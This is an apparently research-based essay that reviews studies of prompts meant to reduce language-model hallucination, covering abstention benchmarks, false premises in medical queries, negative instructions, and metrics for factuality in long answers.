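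In Zong and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini answered every question when the prompt gave no permission to decline. This is hard to reconcile with Kalai and colleagues' test, in which the same model declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without any guidance about guessing. Zong and colleagues' "question only" prompt required the reply to begin with "Answer:", which may itself discourage declining, and they set the model to its minimum reasoning effort. A developer whose prompt demands a fixed answer format may therefore be unintentionally discouraging the model from declining, and permission to decline might partly undo that.

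(The paper's appendix lists the identifier for GPT-5.5 beside GPT-5 mini's name. Getting only 13% of these questions right fits the smaller model much better.)

One I-CALM result did transfer to other models. Adding the principles to the payoffs gave the highest $J$ in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three question sets. This comparison included only earlier versions of the same prompt, not a confidence cut-off.

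### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* tests a different skill, which is abstaining when a question calls for it. It contains more than 35,000 such questions, drawn from 20 datasets and sorted into six kinds, along with answerable ones. The last column of the table gives Llama 3.1 8B's abstention recall, the share of the questions calling for abstention on which it abstained.

| Kind of question | Example | Llama 3.1 8B |
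|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Stale | What is the latest audience score for a current TV series? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | 73% |
| Missing context | A maths problem without the numbers it depends on | 69% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? | 82% |

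The benchmark defines abstention broadly, so a reply counts if it asks which team "we" refers to or points out that Mark Twain wrote *Tom Sawyer*. This model did worst on questions with false premises. OLMo 7B, another small model, answered the Orwell question as if its premise were true and invented dates for when he began and finished the book.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Size made little difference among the 20. When a question called for abstaining, Llama 3.1 did so 66% of the time on average with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

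Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out a long series of steps before its final answer, made results much worse. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall of abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| With reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
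| With reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The drop averages 24 percentage points, and it also appeared in maths and science, the subjects this kind of training concentrates on. For one dataset, the researchers took school maths problems and deleted everything before the final question. One became "How many bolts in total does it take?" The reasoning model s1.1 treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. On another problem, about a sliding ladder, its reasoning included several statements that the ladder's length wasn't given, but the model still chose one of the four options.

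Giving s1.1 more room to reason generally made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The researchers suspect that training models to answer correctly biases them towards giving a definite answer. If so, an instruction to decline has to counteract that bias, even when the model has noticed the problem with the question while reasoning.

### A system prompt that describes what to look for

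The researchers then tried a long system prompt. It told the model to say "I don't know" rather than guess when there was too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. It also gave the date when the model's knowledge ended. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained in more of the cases where they should, and the paper reports no significant loss of answers where an answer was warranted.

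Hintsanen's small test had a similar result. When users demanded confident answers to ten unanswerable questions, GPT-4o-mini answered five of them confidently. With an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, it gave no confident answers.

This looks much better than GPT-5 mini's loss of half its correct answers on PopQA. The main reason is that the two tests require different judgements. Most *AbstentionBench* questions, or the text that comes with them, contain a sign that the model should abstain, such as a missing number or an impossible date. The prompt can describe such signs and the model can look for them. PopQA questions have no such flaw. A question about an obscure novelist looks the same whether or not the model can answer it correctly, so the instruction can work only if the model judges its own memory well. Xiros and colleagues' results on unsolvable maths fit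 this explanation, since their cues raised abstention on flawed problems without raising it much on sound ones.

The two papers also measure unwarranted abstention differently. Zong and colleagues count the correct answers that a model withheld. *AbstentionBench* reports the precision of abstention under its system prompt, which is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision can change little even when false abstentions rise sharply. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 3 of 100 answerable ones. Its precision is 95%. If a new prompt raises those numbers to 80 and 6, precision falls only to 93%, although the model declines twice as many answerable questions.

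The grading may also inflate the results. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time. Its instructions included the label showing whether the question called for abstention, and a warning that the label could be unreliable. If the label influenced the grader, both recall and precision would be too high.

### An invented disease in a medical case

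A false premise can do more harm when the user states it as a fact and asks about something else. Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a study of this in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They wrote 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease. One chatbot described the non-existent Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches, according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*.

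According to Medical Economics (2025), models without safeguards hallucinated in up to 83% of simulated cases. A one-line caution in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%, one of the largest effects of any anti-hallucination instruction. This suggests that GPT-5 could often detect that the detail was invented but didn't point it out unless the prompt told it to be careful.

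However, every query in the 2025 journal study contained an invented detail, so a model that flagged every detail as doubtful would have scored perfectly. The follow-up's abstract also gives no figure for correct content lost, such as real diseases that the model wrongly flagged or left out. These losses could easily outweigh the benefit, because most medical notes don't contain invented diseases. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 cases include one. At GPT-5's rates, the warning would prevent the model from accepting about 6 of them. If it also made the model wrongly flag a genuine detail in 6 of the other 990 cases, and both errors were equally harmful, the warning would have no net benefit.

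A fairer test would include real but rare diseases alongside the invented ones, as Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did with real and invented terms in their training experiment. It would also have to distinguish "I don't recognize this name" from "this disease does not exist." A model cannot tell from memory alone whether someone invented a disease or doctors named it after the model's training ended. The first reply would be accurate in both cases, but the second would be a fabrication if the disease were real.

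*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a related study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), varied how false medical claims were argued but did not test a warning. Models were generally better at spotting a fallacy when the prompt used an explicit one than when the wording was neutral. Larger models also tended to be harder to mislead, with exceptions. A false detail in an otherwise ordinary case note comes with no fallacious argument to arouse suspicion, which may partly explain why models so often accept it.

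## Which wordings work better, and which backfire?

A single caution in the prompt made GPT-5 far less likely to accept invented medical details, while longer instructions in other tests changed almost nothing. The tests used different models and questions, so wording can't explain all of the difference in results. But anti-hallucination instructions also call for different behaviors, some of which are easier for a model than others.

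| Request | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prohibition | "Do not hallucinate." | Avoid an error by whatever means it has |
| Permission to decline | "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'" | Judge whether it knows the answer |
| Restriction to a source | "Use only the attached report." | Set aside what it learned in training |
| Quoting first | "Copy out the relevant sentences, then answer from them." | Find evidence before answering |
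| Checking a draft | "If you can't find a supporting quote for a claim, remove that claim" | Compare finished claims with the evidence |

The example of permission comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose prompt also lists "I don't know" among its sample answers, so declining fits the required format. The example of checking comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As of October 2025, its guide to reducing hallucinations recommended every approach in the table except the bare prohibition.

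### The bare phrase

No published experiment appears to have tested "do not hallucinate" on its own. Existing studies combine similar wording with other instructions, as with Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's "Don't make it up" and I-CALM's line about telling the truth. It would be easy to ask a model the same questions with and without the phrase, change nothing else, and count the correct answers, the wrong answers and both kinds of abstention.

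Developers often use prohibitions, despite the lack of evidence that they work. About 31% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection taken from software code, contain at least one negative instruction, and some of these instructions target hallucination.

*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) calls "Do not hallucinate" less "operational" than telling a model to use only the provided sources and to reply "not enough information" when evidence is missing. The longer instruction names two actions that a developer can check. The tutorial still recommends prohibitions for hard limits, such as not inventing citations. It does not support this advice with a test.

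An experiment on a different problem offers some indirect support. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models played people with a particular trait, such as frugality, and the trait spilled over into answers it should not have affected. A bare prohibition contained the spillover in 5 of 18 clear cases, while an instruction that supplied a default way to answer contained it in 14. If fabrication works similarly, a prohibition will do better when the prompt also gives the model something else to write, such as "I don't know".

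### Permission to decline, and warnings

Anthropic writes in its guide that giving a model permission to admit uncertainty "can drastically reduce false information". The example prompt asks the model to analyse a report on a company takeover and lets it reply that it doesn't have enough information for a confident assessment. The guide gives no figures for this or any other technique, and it doesn't mention any loss of correct answers.

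Other researchers' results support Anthropic's word "drastically" for some models, such as GPT-5 mini on PopQA, though permission also halved that model's correct answers. The effect on Anthropic's own models looks smaller. In Chandradevan and colleagues' test with missing passages, permission to answer "unknown" reduced wrong answers by only 4 to 6 percentage points for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Those models used a search tool, whereas Anthropic's example supplies the whole report. Anthropic may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

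*AbstentionBench* suggests that its system prompt might be useful in practice but is unlikely to fix models' underlying failure to reason about uncertainty.

A warning that the user may be wrong is a different request, and the medical studies described earlier didn't report whether it made models doubt true details. In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested older models for both the benefit and this harm. They asked Llama-2 to complete false statements such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". It corrected the false premise in 47% of cases and accepted it at least partly in the rest. Adding "Note that the prompt can be misleading as well" improved this result.

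When given true versions of the same statements, the model completed nearly all of them correctly without the warning, but got more of them wrong with it. Combining the warning with worked examples of both true and false statements gave the best results, because the examples showed the model when to object and when to complete the statement. Even this combination caused some errors on the true statements.

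### Naming a source and quoting from it

In 2023, Orion Weller and colleagues found that adding phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to questions led to answers with more text that matched Wikipedia word for word. But the models were still writing from memory, and an answer can share wording with Wikipedia and still be wrong.

Models can also invent the attribution. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer that cites "reports from Le Monde" as evidence of a secret security agreement between France and Italy that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, attributed an invented quotation to an Intel processor manual. A named source can make a fabrication more convincing, so asking a model to name one is safer when the prompt contains the source or someone checks it.

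Later experiments on source restriction included the source text in the prompt. In Li and colleagues' test with altered articles, the restriction made GPT-4.1's summaries more faithful to those articles, but not more factual.

For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic also suggests having the model first copy out the relevant passages word for word, or state that it found none, and then base its analysis only on those passages. *Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a similar prompt that tells the model to return "No Answer" if it extracts no sentences.

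There is good reason to expect quoting to help, because copying the evidence puts it right before the answer, in the text the model is continuing. An ordinary program can also check whether each quotation appears in the document. But Anthropic doesn't compare results with and without quoting, and none of the controlled experiments described so far isolates its effect. Anthropic's example prompt also restricts the source and gives the model a way to report missing evidence, so a good result for the whole prompt wouldn't show that quoting was responsible.

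Quoting first could also reduce the number of correct answers. In the earlier example of the shop's notice, a model looking for a sentence about closing time would find none to quote, even though it could work out the time.

### Checking a draft

Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, makes a model check its own answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes its four steps:

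1. The model writes a draft.
2. It picks out the important facts and writes a question to test each one.
3. It answers each question independently.
4. It revises the draft using those answers.

Suppose a draft says that a novelist was born in Lyon. If the model is then asked separately, "Where was she born?", without seeing the draft, it may give a different answer. But if it has learned a false birthplace, it may give the same wrong answer twice and treat the agreement as confirmation. The 2026 paper similarly warns about using the method without outside data.

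Researchers disagree about how well models can correct themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research in which repeated self-feedback improved performance on some tasks, but it also reports that models generally fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and may make it worse. When Varshney and colleagues told Llama-2 to rewrite its answers and fix any factual errors, it corrected some false statements but introduced errors into some true ones, mostly by inserting the word "not".

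Checking is more likely to help when the evidence is in the prompt. In *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025), a model had to find when a patient's symptoms began. Adding a self-checking step to the worked examples in the prompt raised the F1 score for the extracted details from 0.86 to 0.94. The researchers tested this step on only one type of detail.

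Some reported gains are weak evidence of how well a model can check its own answers unaided. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025) gave the model the correct answer along with its own and asked whether its own was right. Developers wouldn't need this check if their product already had the correct answer.

Training a model to check its own facts may work better than prompting it to do so. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that models trained this way made fewer errors with little loss of correct answers. The alternatives it tested, including repeated sampling, reduced errors mainly through abstention and lost many more correct answers.

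In Anthropic's version, the model looks for a quotation to support each claim in a press release. If it finds none, it replaces the claim with empty brackets. The brackets let readers see that the model removed a claim, which may have been true.

### Does "do not" bring the error to mind?

Some developers worry that telling a language model "do not hallucinate" could cause hallucination, just as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) makes a related claim, that naming a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the prompt says not to. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) describes a similar effect in image generators.

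Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer. Rana measured the probability of that word before and after telling the model not to use it. When the initial probability was at least 80%, the model still used the word in 44% of its answers. But the ban helped, since Rana's averages imply that it lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points on these prompts.

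When the word's probability was below 20% without the ban, adding the ban changed it very little on average. The probability rose by 41 percentage points on the 62 prompts where the model's top answer contained the word with the ban in place, and fell by 2 points on the other 942. Part of that rise comes from how the prompts were grouped, because a word must have a high probability to appear in the top answer. Rana concludes that naming a forbidden word can prompt a model to use it, but most failures happen because the ban is too weak.

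The text that follows a ban may also matter. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found a stronger rebound when that text was longer or more meaningful, while repetitive text helped the models comply.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found that probes could detect a forbidden concept in a model's hidden states even when the model never named it. This is unsurprising, since a model has to represent a concept to avoid it. The researchers had expected a ban to draw more attention to the concept than an ordinary mention, but on average it drew slightly less.

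The prompts in all these experiments forbid a particular word, topic or object, whereas "do not hallucinate" forbids a kind of mistake. Including the word "hallucinate" might lead a model to talk about hallucination, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model invent someone's birthday. An instruction that names the false content, such as "do not say the café is on Main Street", could more plausibly backfire because it puts a wrong address into the prompt.

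Models may also follow negative instructions less reliably than positive ones. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They asked for answers of an exact length and worded the request in several ways. The table shows the average results for 11 models, with eight words as the example length.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% |
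| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% |

Using "do not" lowered compliance by about 10 points in one sentence and not at all in another. In a further test with nine models, a positive sentence that mentioned the number only at the end reduced compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, nearly as low as the worst wording in the table. Sentence length and the position of the number therefore matter as well as negation. The worst wording also differed between models, so developers should test a prompt on the model they plan to use. Counting words is a very different task from avoiding fabrication, but the experiment gives little support to a general rule against "do not".

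The main results of Varshney and colleagues' study don't test that rule. The researchers asked three models for facts about famous people, then for facts that contained a negation, such as a prize that someone had not won. The share of hallucinated statements rose from 26% to 59% for Llama-2, from 26% to 72% for Vicuna and from 42% to 60% for Orca-2. The models were bad at writing true negative facts, but this experiment didn't measure how they respond to a prohibition.

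### Examples that don't exist

One surprising result suggests that encouraging hallucination may be useful. Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024), in *Null-Shot Prompting*, told models to use the examples in an "Examples" section that wasn't in the prompt. On one set of arithmetic problems, this instruction raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score by 38% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 34%, relative to their scores without it.

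The researchers suggest that the instruction made the models more creative, which helps with arithmetic because a problem can be solved in many ways. But they measured whether the final answers were right, not how much the models made up in their working. A model could solve a problem correctly without inventing any examples, for instance if the extra sentence led it to show more of its working.

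The gains also didn't extend to recall. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, eight of the ten models did worse, and Claude 3 Opus's score fell by 76%. Some of that loss may reflect good behaviour, because the researchers saw some models refuse the request or ask for the missing section, and a reply that points out the problem gets no credit on a trivia test. A change in score with this prompt therefore doesn't show whether a model fabricates more or less.

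### Short answers and fixed forms

Asking for a short answer can encourage fabrication, even though the instruction doesn't mention facts. Le Jeune and colleagues at the AI testing company Giskard asked 17 models questions based largely on satirical stories. Some system prompts were neutral, and others asked for brevity, for example "in a few words". Each model gave about 440 answers with each kind of prompt. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false stories, with drops of up to 20%.

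In Giskard's announcement of the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal needs more space than a wrong answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the graders also accepted a reply saying that the model knew of no such event, which takes only a few words. Another possibility is that a request for a few words suggests the user expects a name or a number. Neither explanation has been tested. The result comes from questions built on false stories, so it doesn't show that brevity makes ordinary answers less accurate.

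The models in that test date from early 2025 or before. In a December 2025 update, Giskard (2025) reported that the newest flagship models were no better on factual questions than those from 18 months earlier. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* also reports that more capable models resisted misinformation better. Neither finding shows whether brevity still has the same effect. Apple's mail prompt combined a 50-word limit with "Do not hallucinate", so the two instructions could have had opposite effects.

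A prompt can also make an honest answer impossible. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, a field that publishes much of its best-known work at conferences rather than in journals. The prompt required the models to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and banned explanations. Niimi ran the prompt with the models' step-by-step reasoning on, then with it off or at its minimum.

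| References produced | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real, with details falsified to resemble a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Nonexistent | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these problems | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

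The bottom row, calculated by subtraction, shows that reasoning helped both models find many more real journal articles. But the share of references that were falsified or invented also rose, from about 13% for each model to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for Gemini. In one case, a model cited a real conference paper as a journal article and made up the volume and page numbers. Such a reference is harder to catch than one to a nonexistent paper because a search for the title finds a real paper.

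Niimi sensibly recommends giving models a way out, such as permission to answer "I don't know", but the study didn't test this. Every run used the same strict prompt, so the results show the effect of reasoning under that prompt, not how many errors the prompt itself caused.

Le Jeune and colleagues saw a similar problem when models had to fill in the inputs for a software tool. If the user left out a required value, the models tended to invent one. A developer can reduce the pressure to do this by allowing "unknown" as a value, if the software can handle it.

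### Requests that sound like routine work

The user's wording matters too. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models were up to 15% worse at rejecting a false claim when the user sounded sure of it. In a related study of programming, Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models 270 requests that no code could satisfy, because either the task was impossible or the request named something that didn't exist. One request asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented software package, and all but one of the models treated it as real.

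The researchers framed the requests in ten ways. The models hallucinated 64% of the time when the request was for a company's internal documentation, compared with 43% when the user was learning the language and 44% when the user asked a quick question. The rate was 52% for requests with a deadline and 56% for requests from a boss. Pressure therefore seems to matter less than whether the task sounds already decided.

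This comparison is limited because each request appeared in only one of the ten forms, so the internal-documentation requests may have been harder to recognize as impossible. The forms ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but each form had only 21 to 32 requests, and the gap of 21 percentage points could plausibly be from 8 to 34.

Dasu and colleagues also calculated that the prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%. "The prompt" here means the whole request, including its subject, and much of the variation came from what users asked for. The models invented details for 94% of requests that named nonexistent JavaScript packages, but accepted only 14% of misspelled names of real packages. The figures therefore don't mean that rewording a request has twice as much effect as choosing a better model.

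The study didn't test an anti-hallucination instruction. One might help in the 19% of hallucinations where the model warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. But in 66% of all hallucinations, the model gave no warning. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking package names against official registries, since attackers can register names that models invent. That check would miss cases where a model writes code with real packages but falsely describes it as using the invented one.

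## What is lost in summaries and long answers?

A model that doubts its answer to a short question can either give it or withhold it. In a summary or a long answer, it can also withdraw part of what it was going to write. Suppose a news article says that a bridge closed on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports, and a model is about to write that they found cracks in all four. It could avoid stating this as fact in four ways:

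| Change | Resulting sentence | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the claim | The bridge closed on Tuesday. | No reason for the closure |
| Make it vaguer | The bridge closed on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in some of its supports. | No number |
| Hedge it | The bridge closed on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks, possibly in all four supports. | A wrong number to check |
| Copy the source | The bridge closed on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. | No loss here, but copying everything wouldn't shorten the article |

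### Copying more of the source

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked whether newer summarization methods were more faithful only because they copied more. In one test, they trained BART, a language model of the time, to write headlines from the opening sentences of news articles. They split the training examples into four groups by how many of each headline's words came from the article, and trained a model on each group, with no special training in faithfulness. They compared these four models with one trained on all the examples and with two published methods for improving faithfulness, Loss Truncation and DAE.

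| Model | Headline words taken from the article | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Group with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |

The paper calls the middle column "coverage", a third sense of the word alongside answer coverage (the share of questions answered) and content coverage (the share of relevant facts included). A one-word summary would have 100% coverage in the paper's sense if the word came from the article.

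DAE and Loss Truncation were 3 to 4 points more faithful than ordinary training on all the examples, but they also copied more. A line through the four groups' results predicts faithfulness of about 87.5% and 87.8% at the same levels of copying, so neither method did better than training on headlines that copy more.

Copying explains only part of the improvement in Ladhak and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it explains most of it. The two methods copied only 2 to 3 points more than the ordinary model, and on that line this corresponds to less than one point of faithfulness. The ordinary model was also about 4 points below the line, and the third group's model was more faithful than the ordinary model while copying less. Still, a developer could have matched the two methods just by choosing different training examples.

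The researchers also showed that a model can be faithful without copying so much. They used human judgments to pick the best headline from the four groups' models, favouring faithful headlines with the most rewording. Of the headlines picked, 98% were faithful, and only 64% of their words came from the article. An automatic selector did less well, but one version still picked headlines that were more faithful and less copied than the ordinary model's. At least one of the four models had usually written a faithful headline, and the main difficulty was identifying it.

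Copying has another benefit, which is that readers can check the result more easily. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared five kinds of answer:

- Extracts: passages from the sources, as in search results.
- Quotations: word-for-word quotes joined by a few other words.
- Paraphrase: new wording with exactly the same information.
- Entailed answers: new wording that may leave information out or draw conclusions, but adds no claims of its own.
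- Free writing: text that may also contain claims without a source.

People rated answers to four kinds of question, including requests for medical advice. As the answers moved from extracts towards free writing, people rated them up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50% and checking a citation took up to three times as long. Some of the loss came from the study's design, because the researchers produced the free answers by telling GPT-4 to add information to the quoted ones.

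An answer that the source entails is faithful by definition, no matter how much it leaves out. A model can therefore follow an instruction to add nothing to the source and still omit much of what the source says.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used precision score for long answers, the share of an answer's atomic claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

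Grading whole sentences would be too crude. In biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, sentences averaged 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, compared with 42.5% for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

Min and colleagues warn that FActScore measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by declining often or stating fewer facts. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT only 0.5%, and the score excludes declined requests. Errors were also more common towards the end of a biography, so a model that stopped early would look more accurate.

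*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that about 94.5% of claims were supported when the researchers asked for 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the longer biographies contained nearly five times as many true claims and almost nine times as many false ones.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues proposed a score called F1@K that also rewards detail. Recall normally requires a list of everything the answer should have included, but as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, nobody can usually write such a list for an open question. F1@K replaces the list with a number, $K$, which *FactReasoner* (2025) describes as the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones,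 then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}.$$

Suppose an answer contains 15 true claims and 5 false ones. After the developer adds an anti-hallucination instruction, the model gives a shorter answer with 11 true claims and 1 false one.

| Answer | Precision | F1 at K = 10 | F1 at K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 true, 5 false | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
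| 11 true, 1 false | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The model's shorter answer contains four fewer false claims than the longer one, but also four fewer true ones. Which answer is better depends on how many facts the reader needs: the shorter one for up to 13, and the longer one for 14 or more.

Researchers often choose $K$ for convenience. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, note that $K$ is often the median number of claims in the answers being compared. Adding or removing a model can therefore change $K$, and they found that this changed the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1.

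They also found that a model can gain precision by saying less. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods meant to improve factuality and had each version write biographies. The version trained with FAITH wrote very short answers, with an average of 0.4 supported claims compared with 12 for the original model. It had the highest precision, at 37.4% against the original model's 35.1%, but its recall was 1.9% and its F1@K was the lowest.

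F1@K rewards padding, as does the quota of 32 claims described earlier. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. F1@K also weights every claim equally, so leaving out a patient's drug allergy lowers the score no more than leaving out a hobby. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes measuring recall against a list of facts taken from documents retrieved for the question, so that missing facts can be identified.

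### Vaguer claims and hedged ones

F1@K also doesn't measure vagueness, because "born in the nineteenth century" counts as one supported claim, just like an exact date. But a vague claim can still be much more useful than none. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of Google's Bard chatbot, which stated in a 2023 demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The claim was wrong by almost two decades, but without the words "very first" it would have been true and still informative.

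Goren and colleagues built a system that makes such changes automatically. The model writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions and rates those too. If its confidence that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, is too low, for example, it might give only the month or the year. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does. The model then rewrites the answer.

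To compare making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them, the researchers measured how much information remained, scoring each claim by how far it narrows the possibilities. "Born in London" fits fewer people than "born in England", so it carries more information. They plotted the error rate against the share of information kept, which gives a risk-coverage curve for long answers. Across five models and two sets of questions, making claims vaguer gave a better curve than deleting them, reducing the area under the curve (smaller is better) by up to 36%.

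The system also did better than having the model revise its own answer, which is closer to what a developer can achieve with a prompt. A developer could still ask for the same behaviour in a prompt, for instance by telling the model to give only the year if it is unsure of the exact date. This is more specific than "do not hallucinate", which leaves unclear whether the model should omit a doubtful date or give only the year.

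Hedging keeps all the detail and leaves the checking to the reader. Hedged claims are also hard to score. If a grader turns "possibly in all four supports" into the claim that all four had cracks, the hedged sentence counts as an error. If the grader keeps the word "possibly", the claim can hardly be wrong, and a model could improve its score by hedging everything.

### Removing claims until a target is met

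*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes conformal factuality, a method in which a developer chooses how often an answer may contain an error, and enough claims are removed to meet that target. For example, the developer might want at least 80% of answers to be free of false claims.

1. The model answers a set of calibration questions, and people mark each claim in its answers as true or false.
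2. A program scores every claim. In the most promising version, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, and the score was the number of those answers that contained the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim.
4. It sorts these cut-offs and chooses one high enough to meet the target.
5. When a new question arrives, it removes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and joins the rest into an answer.

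With nine calibration answers, step 4 chooses the eighth-lowest cut-off. The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question is like the other nine, that cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions: below all nine, between any two of them, or above them all. In eight of the ten positions it is no higher than the chosen one, and the method removes every false claim. For $n$ calibration answers and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the method takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th lowest cut-off, which guarantees that

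$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. Only about 25% of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. The method raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. It removed fewer claims where GPT-4 was already more accurate. The share of answers without false claims rose by about 15 points both on questions that people had typed into Google, where the method removed a quarter of the claims, and on maths problems, where it removed a tenth.

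One original answer listed four men named John Estes, including an American football player. Filtering removed all but the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, so a reader looking for the football player would have found nothing about him.

The guarantee assumes that the new questions resemble the calibration questions, that the people marking the claims are right, and that joining the remaining claims doesn't change their meaning. It applies only on average, so a system that meets an 80% target overall could still fail on most questions about obscure people. The scores don't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, but if they are poor, the method will remove many true claims along with the false ones.

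An empty answer meets the target too, since it contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often left answers with little or no content. The guarantee also did not hold when new questions differed from the calibration questions or when the researchers added distracting material. They recommend reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

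Removing claims one at a time can also damage an argument. If the method deletes the second step of a proof, the third may no longer follow, even if it is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) changes the method so that the remaining claims must also form a coherent argument.

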